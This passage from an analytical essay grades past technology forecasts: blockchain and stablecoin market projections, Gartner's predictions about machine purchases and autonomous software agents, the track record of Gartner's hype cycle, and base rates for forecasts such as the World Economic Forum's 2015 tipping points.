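This method favors the forecast because the total rises when investors bid up the price of bitcoin, even if nobody has moved a house, a bond or a bank deposit onto a blockchain. The Forum's list of consequences included better property records and an explosion in tradable assets, which suggests that it expected ordinary wealth to move onto blockchains.

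On a stricter reading, the forecast covers only stablecoins and tokenised assets. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and a tokenised asset is a token that represents something like a government bond or a share in a fund. Stablecoins were worth $310 billion in December 2025, according to CoinDesk's *Stablecoins & CBDCs Report* (2026). Estimates for tokenised assets ranged from $20 billion to $35 billion. Together they came to about 0.3% of GDP, which is 0.03 times the forecast 10%. If their total value grew at 14% a year, the rate for stablecoins in the year to August 2026, and GDP grew at 5%, they would reach 10% of GDP in about 40 years.

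Growth in stablecoin payments supports the forecast weakly at best. Stablecoin transactions reached $33 trillion in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026). Although that equals 28% of world GDP, the comparison is misleading because GDP counts each finished product once, while the transaction total counts the same digital dollar every time it moves. The $33 trillion was more than 100 times the value of all stablecoins in existence.

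| Forecast | Nearest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2016: two thirds of surveyed banks have blockchains in commercial production by the end of 2018 | No repeat survey | Cannot be graded |
| Gartner: $2 trillion of goods and services tracked a year by 2023 | TradeLens perhaps tracked nearly $1 trillion a year before it closed | Probably missed, ratio unknown |
| Gartner, 2019: 90% of company platforms need replacing by 2021 | Three famous projects ended, but nobody counted the rest | Right direction, share unknown |
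| Gartner, by 2017: $176 billion of business value by 2025 | No definition and no later total | Cannot be graded |
| Gartner, October 2019: half of $3.1 trillion by 2025 | No definition and no later total | Cannot be graded |
| World Economic Forum survey, 2015: 10% of GDP by 2025, counting all crypto assets | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| The same, counting stablecoins and tokenised assets | 0.3% | 0.03 |

### The success of stablecoins

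Stablecoins grew much faster than the business ledgers that most of these forecasts promoted. A company such as Tether or Circle issues a stablecoin on a public blockchain in exchange for a customer's dollar and promises to return the dollar when the customer returns the token. The company holds reserves, such as US government debt, and usually keeps the interest. Anyone with a suitable wallet can send the token abroad at any hour, and a smart contract can hold it or pay it out. Some developers of AI agents also use stablecoins for automatic payments.

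Growth in the stablecoin market has been uneven. Its total market cap reached $188 billion in April 2022 and did not pass that level until November 2024, when it hit $190 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *Stablecoin market cap hits new ATH after more than 2 years*. It climbed to a record $322.4 billion on 17 May 2026. By 13 August it had slipped to $308.0 billion, 14.3% more than a year earlier but no higher than at the start of 2026, according to Reap's *Stablecoin statistics 2026* (2026).

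Stablecoin supply has already fallen behind new forecasts. At the time of the May record, Stablecoin Insider's *Stablecoin Market Cap Hits Record $322 Billion* (2026) described supply as heading for $420 billion by the end of the year. Supply would have had to grow 36% in four and a half months to reach that from the August level.

Most of the demand has come from people trading crypto assets, who use stablecoins to hold dollars between trades. Le (2025), in *Stablecoin Supply Tops $310 Billion in 2025 as Growth Accelerates*, attributed the growth in 2025 mainly to this market rather than to everyday payments. Stablecoins in other currencies were worth nearly $1.2 billion in February 2026, according to Dune's *Local stablecoins report* (2026), or less than half a per cent of the total.

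Forecasters partly anticipated stablecoins. Gartner expected digital cash to provide nearly a quarter of blockchain's value, according to Invest in Blockchain, which gave JPMorgan's JPM Coin and Facebook's planned currency as early examples. Facebook's currency never launched, and much smaller companies came to dominate the stablecoin market.

Gartner's October 2019 press release was also partly right about why business ledgers would disappoint. Gartner called most of them "blockchain-inspired" because they lacked tokens and left central control in place. It expected "blockchain-complete" systems, which would have tokens and no central controller, to gain ground in about three years. Stablecoins fit neither description, because they are tokens on public blockchains but a single company usually issues them, holds the reserves and can freeze a customer's tokens. Users accepted this central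 control to get a token worth a dollar.

Stablecoins also produce income that can be estimated, unlike most "business value". At an interest rate of 4%, reserves of $310 billion would earn issuers about $12 billion a year. Gartner expected digital cash to provide a quarter of its $176 billion by 2025, or $44 billion, and the issuers' interest would cover a little over a quarter of that. Users' savings on bank fees and transfers would add to the total, but nobody has a reliable figure for them.

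## Purchases made by machines

Gartner expected software to own digital money as well as move it. In October, Gartner (2015) predicted that "autonomous software agents outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions by 2020. In the same press release, it forecast that six billion connected things would be "requesting support" by 2018. Three months later, Gartner (2016) predicted that smart machines would make 5% of digital purchases in China in 2020, up from almost none.

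The first of these forecasts was either true before Gartner made it or badly wrong, depending on how independent the software has to be.

### Four levels of machine purchase

A machine purchase is one that nobody approves at the moment of buying. This includes everything from a magazine subscription to a purchase by a program with its own funds, so the table separates four levels by how much people leave to the software.

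| Level | What people decide | What the software decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Product, seller and timing | Nothing | Cat food that arrives every month |
| Automatic rule | Product, seller and the condition for buying | Whether live data meets the condition | A printer that orders ink when it runs low |
| Delegated choice | Goal, budget and limits | What to buy, from whom and at what price | A program that bids for advertising space |
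| Self-funded software | The original program | Everything afterwards, with money it holds itself | A trading program that no one owns |

IBM's ADEPT washing machine followed an automatic rule, since it ordered from one retailer under an existing contract.

Gartner described three stages of machine purchasing in China. In the first, a person tells a device such as an Amazon Echo to order something, which is still a human purchase. In the second, the machine learns its owner's routine and buys with permission given in advance. In the third, it predicts what the owner needs, though the owner can still intervene, so the forecast did not require self-funded software.

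The forecast about all economic transactions did require machines to act outside human control. Gartner acknowledged that algorithms were already taking part in the economy, but didn't consider them fully autonomous because they were "directly tethered to a robust collection of mechanisms controlled by humans". The agents it forecast would "hold value themselves" and run on a blockchain. Four months earlier, Gartner (2015) had reassured clients that "humans can choose to remain in control" of the coming generation of smart machines. Both statements could be true only if people gave up control of 5% of the world's transactions within about five years.

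### Shares and advertising

Share trading is an obvious example of machines buying things. Suppose a pension fund wants 500,000 shares in a supermarket chain. A trader sets the quantity, the highest acceptable price and a deadline. An algorithm then splits the order into thousands of small ones and picks the time and the exchange for each. High-frequency trading firms delegate more to their software, which decides what to buy and sell and often holds shares for less than a second. People set limits on how much the software can risk.

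High-frequency trading firms already had a large share of the market when Gartner made its forecast. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, studied 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

Figures for algorithmic trading in the US range from about 40% to 92%, largely because they measure different things. The 92% figure, which *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) takes from a textbook by Kissell, is the share of 2019 stock volume that traders handled with algorithms of any kind. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025) attributes about 45% of volume to market makers and high-frequency traders, while WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* attributes just over half to high-frequency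 trading. According to the research firm Coalition Greenwich, institutional investors, such as pension funds, send nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms.

An algorithmic trade isn't always a machine purchase, though. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains guidance that ESMA issued in February 2026. Under the guidance, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any one detail of an order, even if a person steps in before the order goes out. By that definition, ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms the exception. The trading firm stays fully responsible for its algorithms, including any supplied by another company, and must be able to suspend those without the supplier's consent. Gartner's forecast excluded software under this kind of control.

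Advertisers have handed even more of their buying to software. When someone opens a news page, the site sends an advertising exchange a description of the reader and of the available ad space. Advertisers' programs estimate what that reader is worth and submit bids, and the winning ad loads, usually within a fraction of a second. Staff choose the budget and the audience, but nobody approves individual purchases, which may cost less than a cent each.

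US companies took in $162.4 billion from automated sales of internet advertising in 2025 and $18.0 billion from non-automated sales, according to IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026). Those figures exclude search advertising, which brought in another $114.2 billion and is also sold mainly by auction. Outside search, the automated share was 90%, about the same as in 2021 (89%), after a dip to 84% in 2023. In some automated sales, people negotiate the price beforehand instead of using an auction, and software handles only the delivery.

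Machines arguably already made 5% of the world's purchases in 2015, when Gartner made its forecast, if one counts purchases rather than dollars and includes those made by automatic rules. If 7.3 billion people had each bought two things a day, 5% of the total would have been about 730 million purchases a day. Advertising exchanges were by then running billions of auctions a day, and many of the bids followed automatic rules. A shoe company's rule, for example, might offer up to a fifth of a cent to reach anyone who had looked at its shoes that week. Standing orders might also have been enough to reach 5%, since direct debits made up about a tenth of payments in Britain in 2015.

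Measured in dollars, advertising falls far short. Even the 2025 figure of $162.4 billion was only about 0.5% of US GDP. Including share trading would raise the total enormously, because the shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2015 were worth more than world GDP. Gartner listed markets and exchanges among the things its agents would run, so financial trades presumably count, although some people would object that reselling a share produces nothing.

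### Printers, chargers and Amazon's buttons

Household machines buy much less, and some of the best-known examples are only partly machine purchases. HP Instant Ink customers pay a fixed monthly fee to print a set number of pages, according to Which?'s *HP Instant Ink*. When the ink runs low, HP automatically ships a cartridge at no extra cost (Staples, *Enroll now to unlock your $12 HP Instant Ink credit*). The printer triggers a delivery but not a payment, because a customer who stays within the page limit pays the same whether or not a cartridge arrives that month. HP reported more than 11 million subscribers in 2022.

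A car that pays for its own electricity is another doubtful case. Under a standard called Plug & Charge, the car stores a digital certificate linked to the driver's account with a charging company. When the driver connects the cable, the charger checks the certificate, starts the current and bills the account. Tesla's cars and chargers work in much the same way. Tesla's chargers delivered a little over 5 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 150 million charges if each averaged 35 kilowatt-hours. The payment is automatic, but a person chooses the charger, drives to it and plugs in the car, which arguably counts as approving the purchase.

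The same objection rules out Amazon's Dash button, a small device that reordered one product, such as a brand of detergent, when a customer pressed it. Amazon introduced the buttons in 2015 and stopped selling them in early 2019. Android Police (2019) listed the company's reasons: its app and website had virtual buttons, some appliances could reorder by themselves, customers were ordering more by voice, and Subscribe & Save deliveries did much the same job. Subscribe & Save is a standing order, a less advanced kind of purchase than the connected button it helped replace.

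A German court had also ruled against the button that January, because customers didn't see the price when they pressed it. Amazon told Fortune (2019) that it would appeal, and called the end of sales "a natural evolution of the program". Existing buttons kept working until Amazon switched them off worldwide on 31 August 2019, according to Android Central's *Amazon is terminating the Dash button on August 31*.

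Dash Replenishment, the reordering service that Amazon announced with the buttons, outlasted them. It opened in January 2016 with Brother printers, a GE washing machine and a blood glucose monitor, and a manufacturer needed only about ten lines of code to add it to a product, as Fortune (2016) reported. By 2019 Amazon had built it into hundreds of products from companies such as Whirlpool and Samsung, according to a CNET article quoted by Boing Boing (2019). The service is now part of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to Amazon, a printer sends data on its ink use to Alexa, which tracks the level and orders a new cartridge. Amazon doesn't seem to publish the number of orders.

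These are real machine purchases, but the printer is hardly an independent customer. Amazon's software calculates when the owner needs ink, and Amazon then takes the order and payment. IBM had hoped for appliances that would make retailers bid against one another.

### The DAO

The closest test of software with its own money was The DAO, the fund that Slock.it's founders wrote for Ethereum in 2016. People sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to a smart contract and received voting tokens in return. The fund had no company or bank account. Anyone could submit a funding proposal. Volunteers called curators would check the recipient, token holders would vote, and the contract would pay if enough of them approved.

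The DAO is a weaker test than it seems because, although its software owned the money, people would have decided how to spend it by voting on every payment.

The DAO never bought anything. Token holders could leave and withdraw their share through a function that sent the ether before reducing their balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited that order with a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance changed, draining about 3.6 million ether.

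Nobody could reverse the withdrawals under The DAO's own rules. But in July most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of its software, which moved the ether to a contract where token holders could reclaim it. Some users refused and kept the original record going as Ethereum Classic. People could still override The DAO, but they had to change the blockchain it ran on. A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so the law still applied to a fund run by software.

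Later programs came closer to what Gartner described. Uniswap, which opened on Ethereum in 2018, is an exchange made of smart contracts. Each contract holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula, and nobody can halt it. Gartner had predicted open-source algorithms "set free on the blockchain" that would run exchanges, so it deserves some credit. But the tokens in a pool belong to depositors, who can take them back, and most people used Uniswap to swap one crypto asset for another.

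Even if every trade on exchanges of this type counts, the total for 2020 was a little over $100 billion. That was between 0.1% and 0.2% of world GDP, and a smaller share of the value of all transactions, which add up to many times GDP. The share is even lower by number of purchases. Ethereum handled about a million transactions of all kinds a day in 2020, while 5% of the world's purchases would have been at least 700 million a day.

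### Grading the three forecasts

Judged fairly, by Gartner's own definition, the 5% forecast was one of the least accurate of the period. It still hasn't come true. AI agents have made some purchases since 2025, but mostly with money that belongs to a person or a company.

The forecast about support requests has no comparable definition. If a thermostat's check for a software update counts as a request, most connected devices request support every week. The number is surely far smaller if only fault reports and orders for parts count. Nobody seems to have published a count under either definition.

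Six billion would have been a very large share of the devices that existed in 2018. If the total grew steadily from Gartner's 6.4 billion in 2016 to IoT Analytics' 11.7 billion in 2020, there were about 8.6 billion in 2018, and 70% of them would have had to request support. ABI Research counted only 6.6 billion devices at the end of 2020, so by its count nearly every device in 2018 would have had to. But Gartner's forecast at the time implied about 11.5 billion devices for 2018, so it may have assumed that only half would need support.

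Nobody appears to have measured the Chinese forecast either, but it is unlikely to have come true because it required so many orders from machines. Couriers in China delivered about 83 billion parcels in 2020, most of them online orders. If each parcel was one purchase, machines would have had to place around 4 billion orders, or one a month from each of 350 million machines. Counting video subscriptions that renew automatically would bring the total closer to the forecast, but Gartner was describing machines that learn their owners' preferences.

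| Forecast | Nearest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2015: software agents in 5% of transactions by 2020, if automatic rules count | Billions of advertising auctions a day by 2015 | Arguably true when made |
| The same, if the software must hold its own money | Trades on smart-contract exchanges equal to between 0.1% and 0.2% of world GDP in 2020 | Below 0.03, and at least 6 years late |
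| Gartner, 2015: six billion things requesting support by 2018 | No count and no definition of a request | Cannot be graded |
| Gartner, 2016: machines make 5% of digital purchases in China in 2020 | No count, but it would have taken about 4 billion orders | Probably missed, ratio unknown |

### Why machines buy ink and advertising

In most successful machine purchases, the machine deals with one seller or with a marketplace whose rules apply to everyone, a contract fixes the terms in advance, the money comes from an ordinary payment account, and a person or company is liable for what the machine does.

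A printer that always orders the same cartridge from the same company avoids most of the difficulty of shopping because it has no offers to compare. Trading programs do compare offers, but shares of the same class in a company are interchangeable, so price and speed are nearly all that matter. A washing machine choosing detergent would have to compare brands, box sizes and delivery times, and account for its owner's allergies.

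A household also gains little when a machine chooses well. A washing machine that saved 50 cents on a box of detergent every month would save its owner $6 a year, and one wrong order could cost more than that. An advertiser that makes a billion purchases a year gains $1 million by saving a tenth of a cent on each. Delegated choice therefore spread first among businesses that buy the same kind of thing repeatedly. Scheibenreif, a Gartner analyst, similarly expected routine purchases such as financial trades and printer ink to change first, in an article for the trade site CIO Dive. His forecast was sensible, though machines were already making both kinds of purchase.

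Ordinary accounts also handled the small, frequent payments that forecasters had expected to go through blockchains. Advertising companies make billions of tiny purchases, which sellers add up and bill together. This works because the buyer and seller have a contract and know who owes the money, so they have little use for a shared ledger that settles each purchase separately.

Liability matters most when the software fails. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, mistakenly traded shares for about 45 minutes and lost the firm some $440 million. Knight had to honour most of the trades, so the firms on the other side did not need to investigate its software before trading with Knight. When The DAO's code failed, its token holders had no firm to cover their loss, and they got their ether back only because thousands of other people agreed to change Ethereum.

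### Machine customers

Gartner kept the idea after 2020 but relaxed the definition. In March 2023 it defined a "machine customer" as a non-human economic actor that obtains goods or services in exchange for payment (Gartner, 2023). Its examples of "bound customers", which follow people's rules within one company's system, were HP Instant Ink, Amazon Dash Replenishment and Tesla's cars. The next stage, "adaptable customers", included automated share trading, and fully "autonomous customers" would come last. Gartner had excluded systems under human control from its 2015 forecast, but in 2023 it cited such systems as evidence that the era of machine customers had "already begun".

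The forecast date also moved. Scheibenreif wrote that there would be 15 billion connected products with "the potential to behave as customers" by 2025, but in October 2023 Gartner (2023) gave the same number for 2028. *Machine Customers Are a Trillion-Dollar Opportunity*, Gartner's page for a book Scheibenreif co-wrote, still gives 2025, although it advertises a third edition updated for AI agents.

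A forecast of "potential" customers is very hard to get wrong, because it includes devices that could buy something but never do. In its March 2023 announcement, Gartner counted 9.7 billion installed devices, including security cameras and smart lights, and wrote that every such product "could become a customer". On that reading, the 15 billion is just another forecast of connected devices. IoT Analytics' counts suggest that the number of connected devices passed 15 billion in about 2023, before either of Gartner's dates.

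In September 2025, Gartner (2025) estimated that three billion business machines could already act as customers, and expected eight billion by 2030. That requires growth of about 20% a year, compared with the 13% that IoT Analytics projects for all connected devices. Such growth is possible if manufacturers add purchasing functions to many more machines, but Gartner's figures again count the machines that could make purchases, not the purchases they make.

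Other forecasts for 2030 are about purchases or money. Gartner's *How Machine Customers Will Impact Future Decision Making* predicts that people and companies will delegate at least 25% of purchasing decisions to machines. Gartner's *Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2024* reports a survey of opinion in which chief executives expect machine customers to provide 15% to 20% of their revenue. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 20% of monetary transactions would be programmable by 2030, giving AI agents "economic agency".

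The last of these closely resembles the 2015 forecast, with four times the share and a date ten years later. It is also easier to satisfy, because a programmable payment doesn't have to involve a purchase by a machine. For example, a tenant could put a deposit into a smart contract and personally approve every step. The 25% forecast clearly concerns purchases, but it doesn't specify how much the machine has to decide. If an ink subscription counts as a delegated decision, so might every direct debit, and much of the 25% could have existed before Gartner made the prediction.

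## The hype cycle as a forecasting tool

Each year Gartner also placed technologies on charts based on its hype cycle, a model in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and recover before most of its intended users adopt it. If the model is right, the end of TradeLens and of the ASX project may only have been the low point before success.

### Five phases and an estimate of years

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe its five phases:

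1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, usually before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Start-ups crowd in and the press speculates, but hardly any companies have adopted the technology.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Suppliers improve their products and companies learn where the technology is useful. Adoption often starts well below 5%.
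5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, typically when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is adopting it.

The phases of the hype cycle have no dates, so readers can check only the "years to plateau", which Gartner shows with a coloured marker for each technology. *3D printing in the context of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics education* (2020) lists the bands as less than 2 years, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, and more than 10. An estimate of 5 to 10 years made in 2016 is right if the plateau begins between 2021 and 2026. An estimate of more than 10 years has no upper limit, so it is wrong only if the technology reaches the plateau within 10 years.

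Gartner described the vertical axis of the hype cycle as "visibility" in 2003, but as a measure of expectations in *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). The two can differ, since a technology may be in the news because everyone expects it to fail. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, criticise the model for this ambiguity. The two ends of the curve also measure somewhat different things because, according to Linden and Fenn, analysts position a young technology mainly by how much hype it gets, and an older one more by its maturity.

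Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, they look at stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries, and argue with colleagues until they agree on a position. They are reluctant to move a technology backwards because that would look like admitting a mistake, but they sometimes do. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that they had moved cloud AI services from the slope back to the trough that year.

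Gartner has also given very different figures for how long the whole cycle takes. Linden and Fenn put it at five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and ten to twenty for a slow one. Mark Raskino, another Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. On its 2024 page, Gartner says that three to five years is common. So a technology's position on the curve is not much help in predicting when it will complete the cycle.

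### The Internet of Things and blockchain on the charts

In 2012 Gartner thought the Internet of Things was more than ten years from the plateau, according to SmartData Collective. By 2014 it had shortened the estimate to five to ten years and moved the technology to the peak. Pew Research Center suggested that the 2014 chart might help explain why people were hearing so much about the subject. Gartner also published a separate chart for IoT technologies that year, and again put the Internet of Things at the peak. The Guardian responded with a headline calling it the most over-hyped technology. IoT Australia's *What a difference a year makes* (2015) called this a little unfair, because Gartner's report had opened by praising the technology's potential to transform industries.

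Gartner's main chart covers emerging technologies of all kinds. Blockchain first appeared on it in 2016, already at the peak. CoinDesk's *Gartner: Blockchain Tech Hits Hype Cycle Peak* reported that IoT platforms were in the same phase. The table tracks both technologies on this chart.

| Year | Internet of Things | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | At the peak, 5 to 10 years | Not shown, but cryptocurrencies were heading for the trough |
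| 2015 | At the peak, 5 to 10 years | Not shown |
| 2016 | Replaced by IoT platforms, at the peak, 5 to 10 years | At the peak, 5 to 10 years |
| 2017 | IoT platforms, still at the peak | Just past the peak, 5 to 10 years |
| 2018 | IoT platforms, past the peak, 5 to 10 years | At the edge of the trough, 5 to 10 years |
| 2019 | Not shown | Not shown, but sliding into the trough on a separate blockchain chart, mostly 5 to 10 years |

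The 2014 and 2015 estimates for the Internet of Things were probably right, at least for factories. They implied that the plateau would begin between 2019 and 2025. McKinsey's review cited a January 2020 article that found about 70% of manufacturers had not moved beyond pilots. If that figure includes manufacturers that had not started, about 30% had moved beyond pilots, which is Gartner's threshold. The 2012 estimate, which put the plateau after 2022, would then have been too cautious. The opposite might be true for homes, since only 10% of households in developed countries had a robot vacuum cleaner or similar machine by the time of McKinsey's review.

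Gartner's chart did better than its device forecast from the same year, which was more than twice the actual number. This is partly because the chart was much less specific, with a five-year window and no quantity.

Under the 2016 estimate, blockchain should have reached the plateau by August 2026, a date that has now passed. Nobody seems to have found close to 30% of companies using blockchains in full operation. Even the Eclipse Foundation's generous survey found only 22% of IoT developers using one in 2020. Gartner expected blockchain to transform a variety of industries, so the growth of stablecoins alone would not make the estimate right. The estimate was probably wrong, though it can't be graded exactly without a defined audience. The later estimates do not expire until 2027, 2028 and 2029.

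Gartner's estimate that blockchain was five to ten years away contained little information. Gartner (2016) chose the technologies on its main chart from more than 2,000, and said it had focused on those that promised a competitive advantage "over the next five to 10 years". A reader who knew only that blockchain was on the chart could have guessed the estimate. The estimate stayed the same from 2016 to 2019, but this isn't necessarily a sign of delay, because a technology that was ten years away in 2016 would have been seven years away in 2019, still within the five-to-ten-year range.

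Gartner (2019) made a more precise forecast that October, when it said the blockchain market would begin to climb out of the trough by 2021. Crypto prices boomed in 2021, but the best-known business projects faltered. We.trade closed in 2022, ASX stopped its project and Maersk announced the end of TradeLens. Gartner was still describing a blockchain "winter" in 2024. If the winter and the trough are the same thing, the forecast was off by at least three years.

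A survey in Gartner (2019), published a month earlier, also shows how optimistic the company's clients could sound. In it, 60% of chief information officers expected "some level of adoption" of blockchain within three years. Between 2016 and 2021, an average of 45% said their organisations had no interest in it. The two figures are consistent only if enthusiasm was unusually high in 2019.

### How many technologies follow the curve

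In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, couldn't find a review of Gartner's old charts, so he wrote one, Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the main chart since 2000, and only a handful had followed the curve roughly as expected. His firm's verdict on Gartner's predictions was "Not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a summary of the review, lists some of the reasons: many technologies died, some progressed unnoticed, and the charts missed some major ones even as they became mainstream.

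Mullany's count is a fair test of the charts but a harsh one of the theory behind them, because Gartner renames some entries and removes older ones to make room for new ones. Analysts have described a three-year limit on how long an entry stays on a chart. The Internet of Things disappeared after 2015 and returned as IoT platforms, so it could not complete the curve under its original name, even though the number of connected devices kept growing.

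In August 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that do slump, it estimated that six in ten never recover.

Academic researchers have mostly tested smaller parts of the model. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy industry from 2003 to 2009. They compared Gartner's positions with the number of news articles and internet searches for three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), which is too few to give an error rate. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and suggested that Gartner base its positions on a mathematical model, which would at least let an outsider repeat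 the calculation.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They thought researchers should keep the idea of hype but not necessarily Gartner's curve, and proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how products spread. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns "vary a lot".

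The evidence is better for the first half of the curve. Shi and Herniman describe research by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels they studied. Shi and Herniman say that academic work in general has done little more than confirm that such episodes happen. That doesn't help a company decide whether or when a technology will recover.

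Newer work hasn't settled how long the cycle takes either. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that some innovations take years to get from hype to productive use, while others may take months or even weeks.

### Gartner's defence

Gartner has never claimed that every technology reaches the plateau. Linden and Fenn wrote that a competitor can make a technology obsolete first, and Gartner marks such technologies "obsolete before plateau". On its 2024 page, Gartner says that "some fall off along the way". Linden and Fenn also called the chart a "snapshot" of how mature technologies are relative to one another. They intended it to stop companies from buying or ignoring a technology based on whether it was fashionable. They recommended other tools, which rate opportunities against each other, for setting priorities within a company.

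This is a reasonable defence of the chart as advice. A manager who remembered only that publicity runs ahead of working products would have been well prepared for blockchain in 2016. But Gartner also attached years to the points, and its analysts have recalled clients who bought a technology early because of its predicted progress and then could not use it.

The exceptions also make the model very hard to refute. Linden and Fenn allow for "fast-track" technologies that skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies that repeat the cycle, and "ghost" technologies that work but stay in the trough for lack of demand. Others are absorbed into larger products or shrink to a niche. The theory is compatible with a technology that succeeds quietly, fails completely or returns every ten years. Gartner could have marked blockchain as likely to become obsolete, but it chose five to ten years,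 so the general warning doesn't excuse that estimate.

Linden and Fenn did make one claim that evidence could contradict. They wrote that most technologies are bound to go through excitement and then disappointment. The Economist's figures suggest otherwise. If a fifth of technologies recover from a slump, and they make up four in ten of those that had one, then only about half of all technologies had a slump in the first place:

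0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

### What a slump says about the future

On the same figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. The Economist did not give the success rate of the half that never slumped, so readers cannot tell whether a slump is a good or bad sign.

Suppose 60% of the half that didn't slump succeeded. The overall success rate would be 50%, and learning that a technology had slumped would lower its chances to 40%. If only 20% of that half succeeded, the overall rate would be 30%, and learning of a slump would raise the chances to 40%. The first case seems more likely, given how many technologies spread without a slump, but neither change is large. The figures are also for breakthrough technologies, which presumably do better than the average entry on Gartner's charts.

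Gartner's 2014 chart illustrates how little a place in the trough helps to predict a technology's future. The Register described cloud computing and virtual reality as both "languishing" there. Cloud computing became the usual way for companies to run software, including the software for their connected devices, while virtual reality is still used mostly for games and specialised training.

Even a sound explanation for a slump can go out of date. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a ghost technology because it worked, but too few people wanted it or could make a business of it. Faster, cheaper home internet later changed that, and streaming became a normal way to watch television.

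Supporters of shared business ledgers can't infer from this that ledgers will eventually succeed. They would have to name the change that would do for ledgers what faster connections did for video. Better software would not have been enough for TradeLens, because other shipping companies saw the platform as Maersk's.

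## How often forecasts of this kind come true

A base rate is the share of past forecasts of a given kind that came true. It gives a starting estimate for a new forecast before anyone looks at the details. To calculate one, a grader has to choose a reference class, a set of past forecasts that seem comparable to the new one, and different choices can produce very different base rates.

In 2015, 78% of respondents to a World Economic Forum survey expected driverless cars to make up 10% of all cars on US roads by 2025. One study of military forecasts found that 76% of predicted technologies existed in working form by the target date. Another study found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts came true at roughly the right time. Device numbers fell short of all 17 forecasts at their target dates. A driverless car is both a new technology and a connected device, so the survey forecast's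 chances could be put at 76%, 37% or close to zero, depending on which of these records is used. At the end of 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several US cities, but they numbered only a few thousand among nearly 300 million vehicles.

A broad class of past forecasts has more cases, but many of them have little to do with the question. Narrowing the class leaves cases that more closely resemble the new forecast, but there are fewer of them and they often come from the same few firms. Graders should at least choose the class before they look at how often its forecasts came true, because anyone who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that gives it.

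### The World Economic Forum's 21 tipping points

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when each of 21 events would happen. They could choose a range of years, "it has already happened" or "never", and the Forum received 816 responses. Its report *Deep Shift* (2015) gives an average date for each event and the share of respondents who expected it within ten years.

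The average dates leave out everyone who answered "never". This matters most for the appointment of the first AI machine to a company's board, which 30.5% of respondents thought would never happen. The others gave an average date of 2026. The Forum considered replacing each "never" with an arbitrary number, such as 50 years, but thought this less sound. Using 50 years would have moved the average to about 2038. A median would have avoided the problem, because the "never" answers could have been ranked after all the dates. The World Economic Forum's blog post *6 Amazing Technologies* (2015) leaves out these qualifications and states that the study "predicts 21 dates".

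Each event in the table is graded as worded, as of the end of 2025. An event is undecidable if two ordinary readings of the words give opposite answers. Events that had already happened by 2015 count as true, since respondents could choose "already happened" as an answer.

| Event by 2025 | Share expecting it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Connected clothes were rare, and only about 6% of people had even a smartwatch | False |
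| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91.0% | About 26% of people were offline, and the main free services had limits | False |
| 1 trillion sensors are connected to the internet | 89.2% | There were about 31 billion devices, so each would have needed 32 sensors | False |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Robots were preparing hospital prescriptions before 2015, but none was a licensed pharmacist | Undecidable |
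| 10% of reading glasses are connected | 85.5% | Smart glasses sold in the millions, while billions of people wear glasses | False |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84.4% | About 74% were online | False |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Small makers sold cars with printed structural parts, but no wholly printed car | Undecidable |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 82.9% | Denmark has used government registers since 1981, which may not count as big data | Undecidable |
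| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | No company sold one | False |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81.1% | The whole 3D printing industry's revenue was about 0.1% of world manufacturing output | False |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | Roughly 60% to 70% did | False |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | About 74% were online | False |
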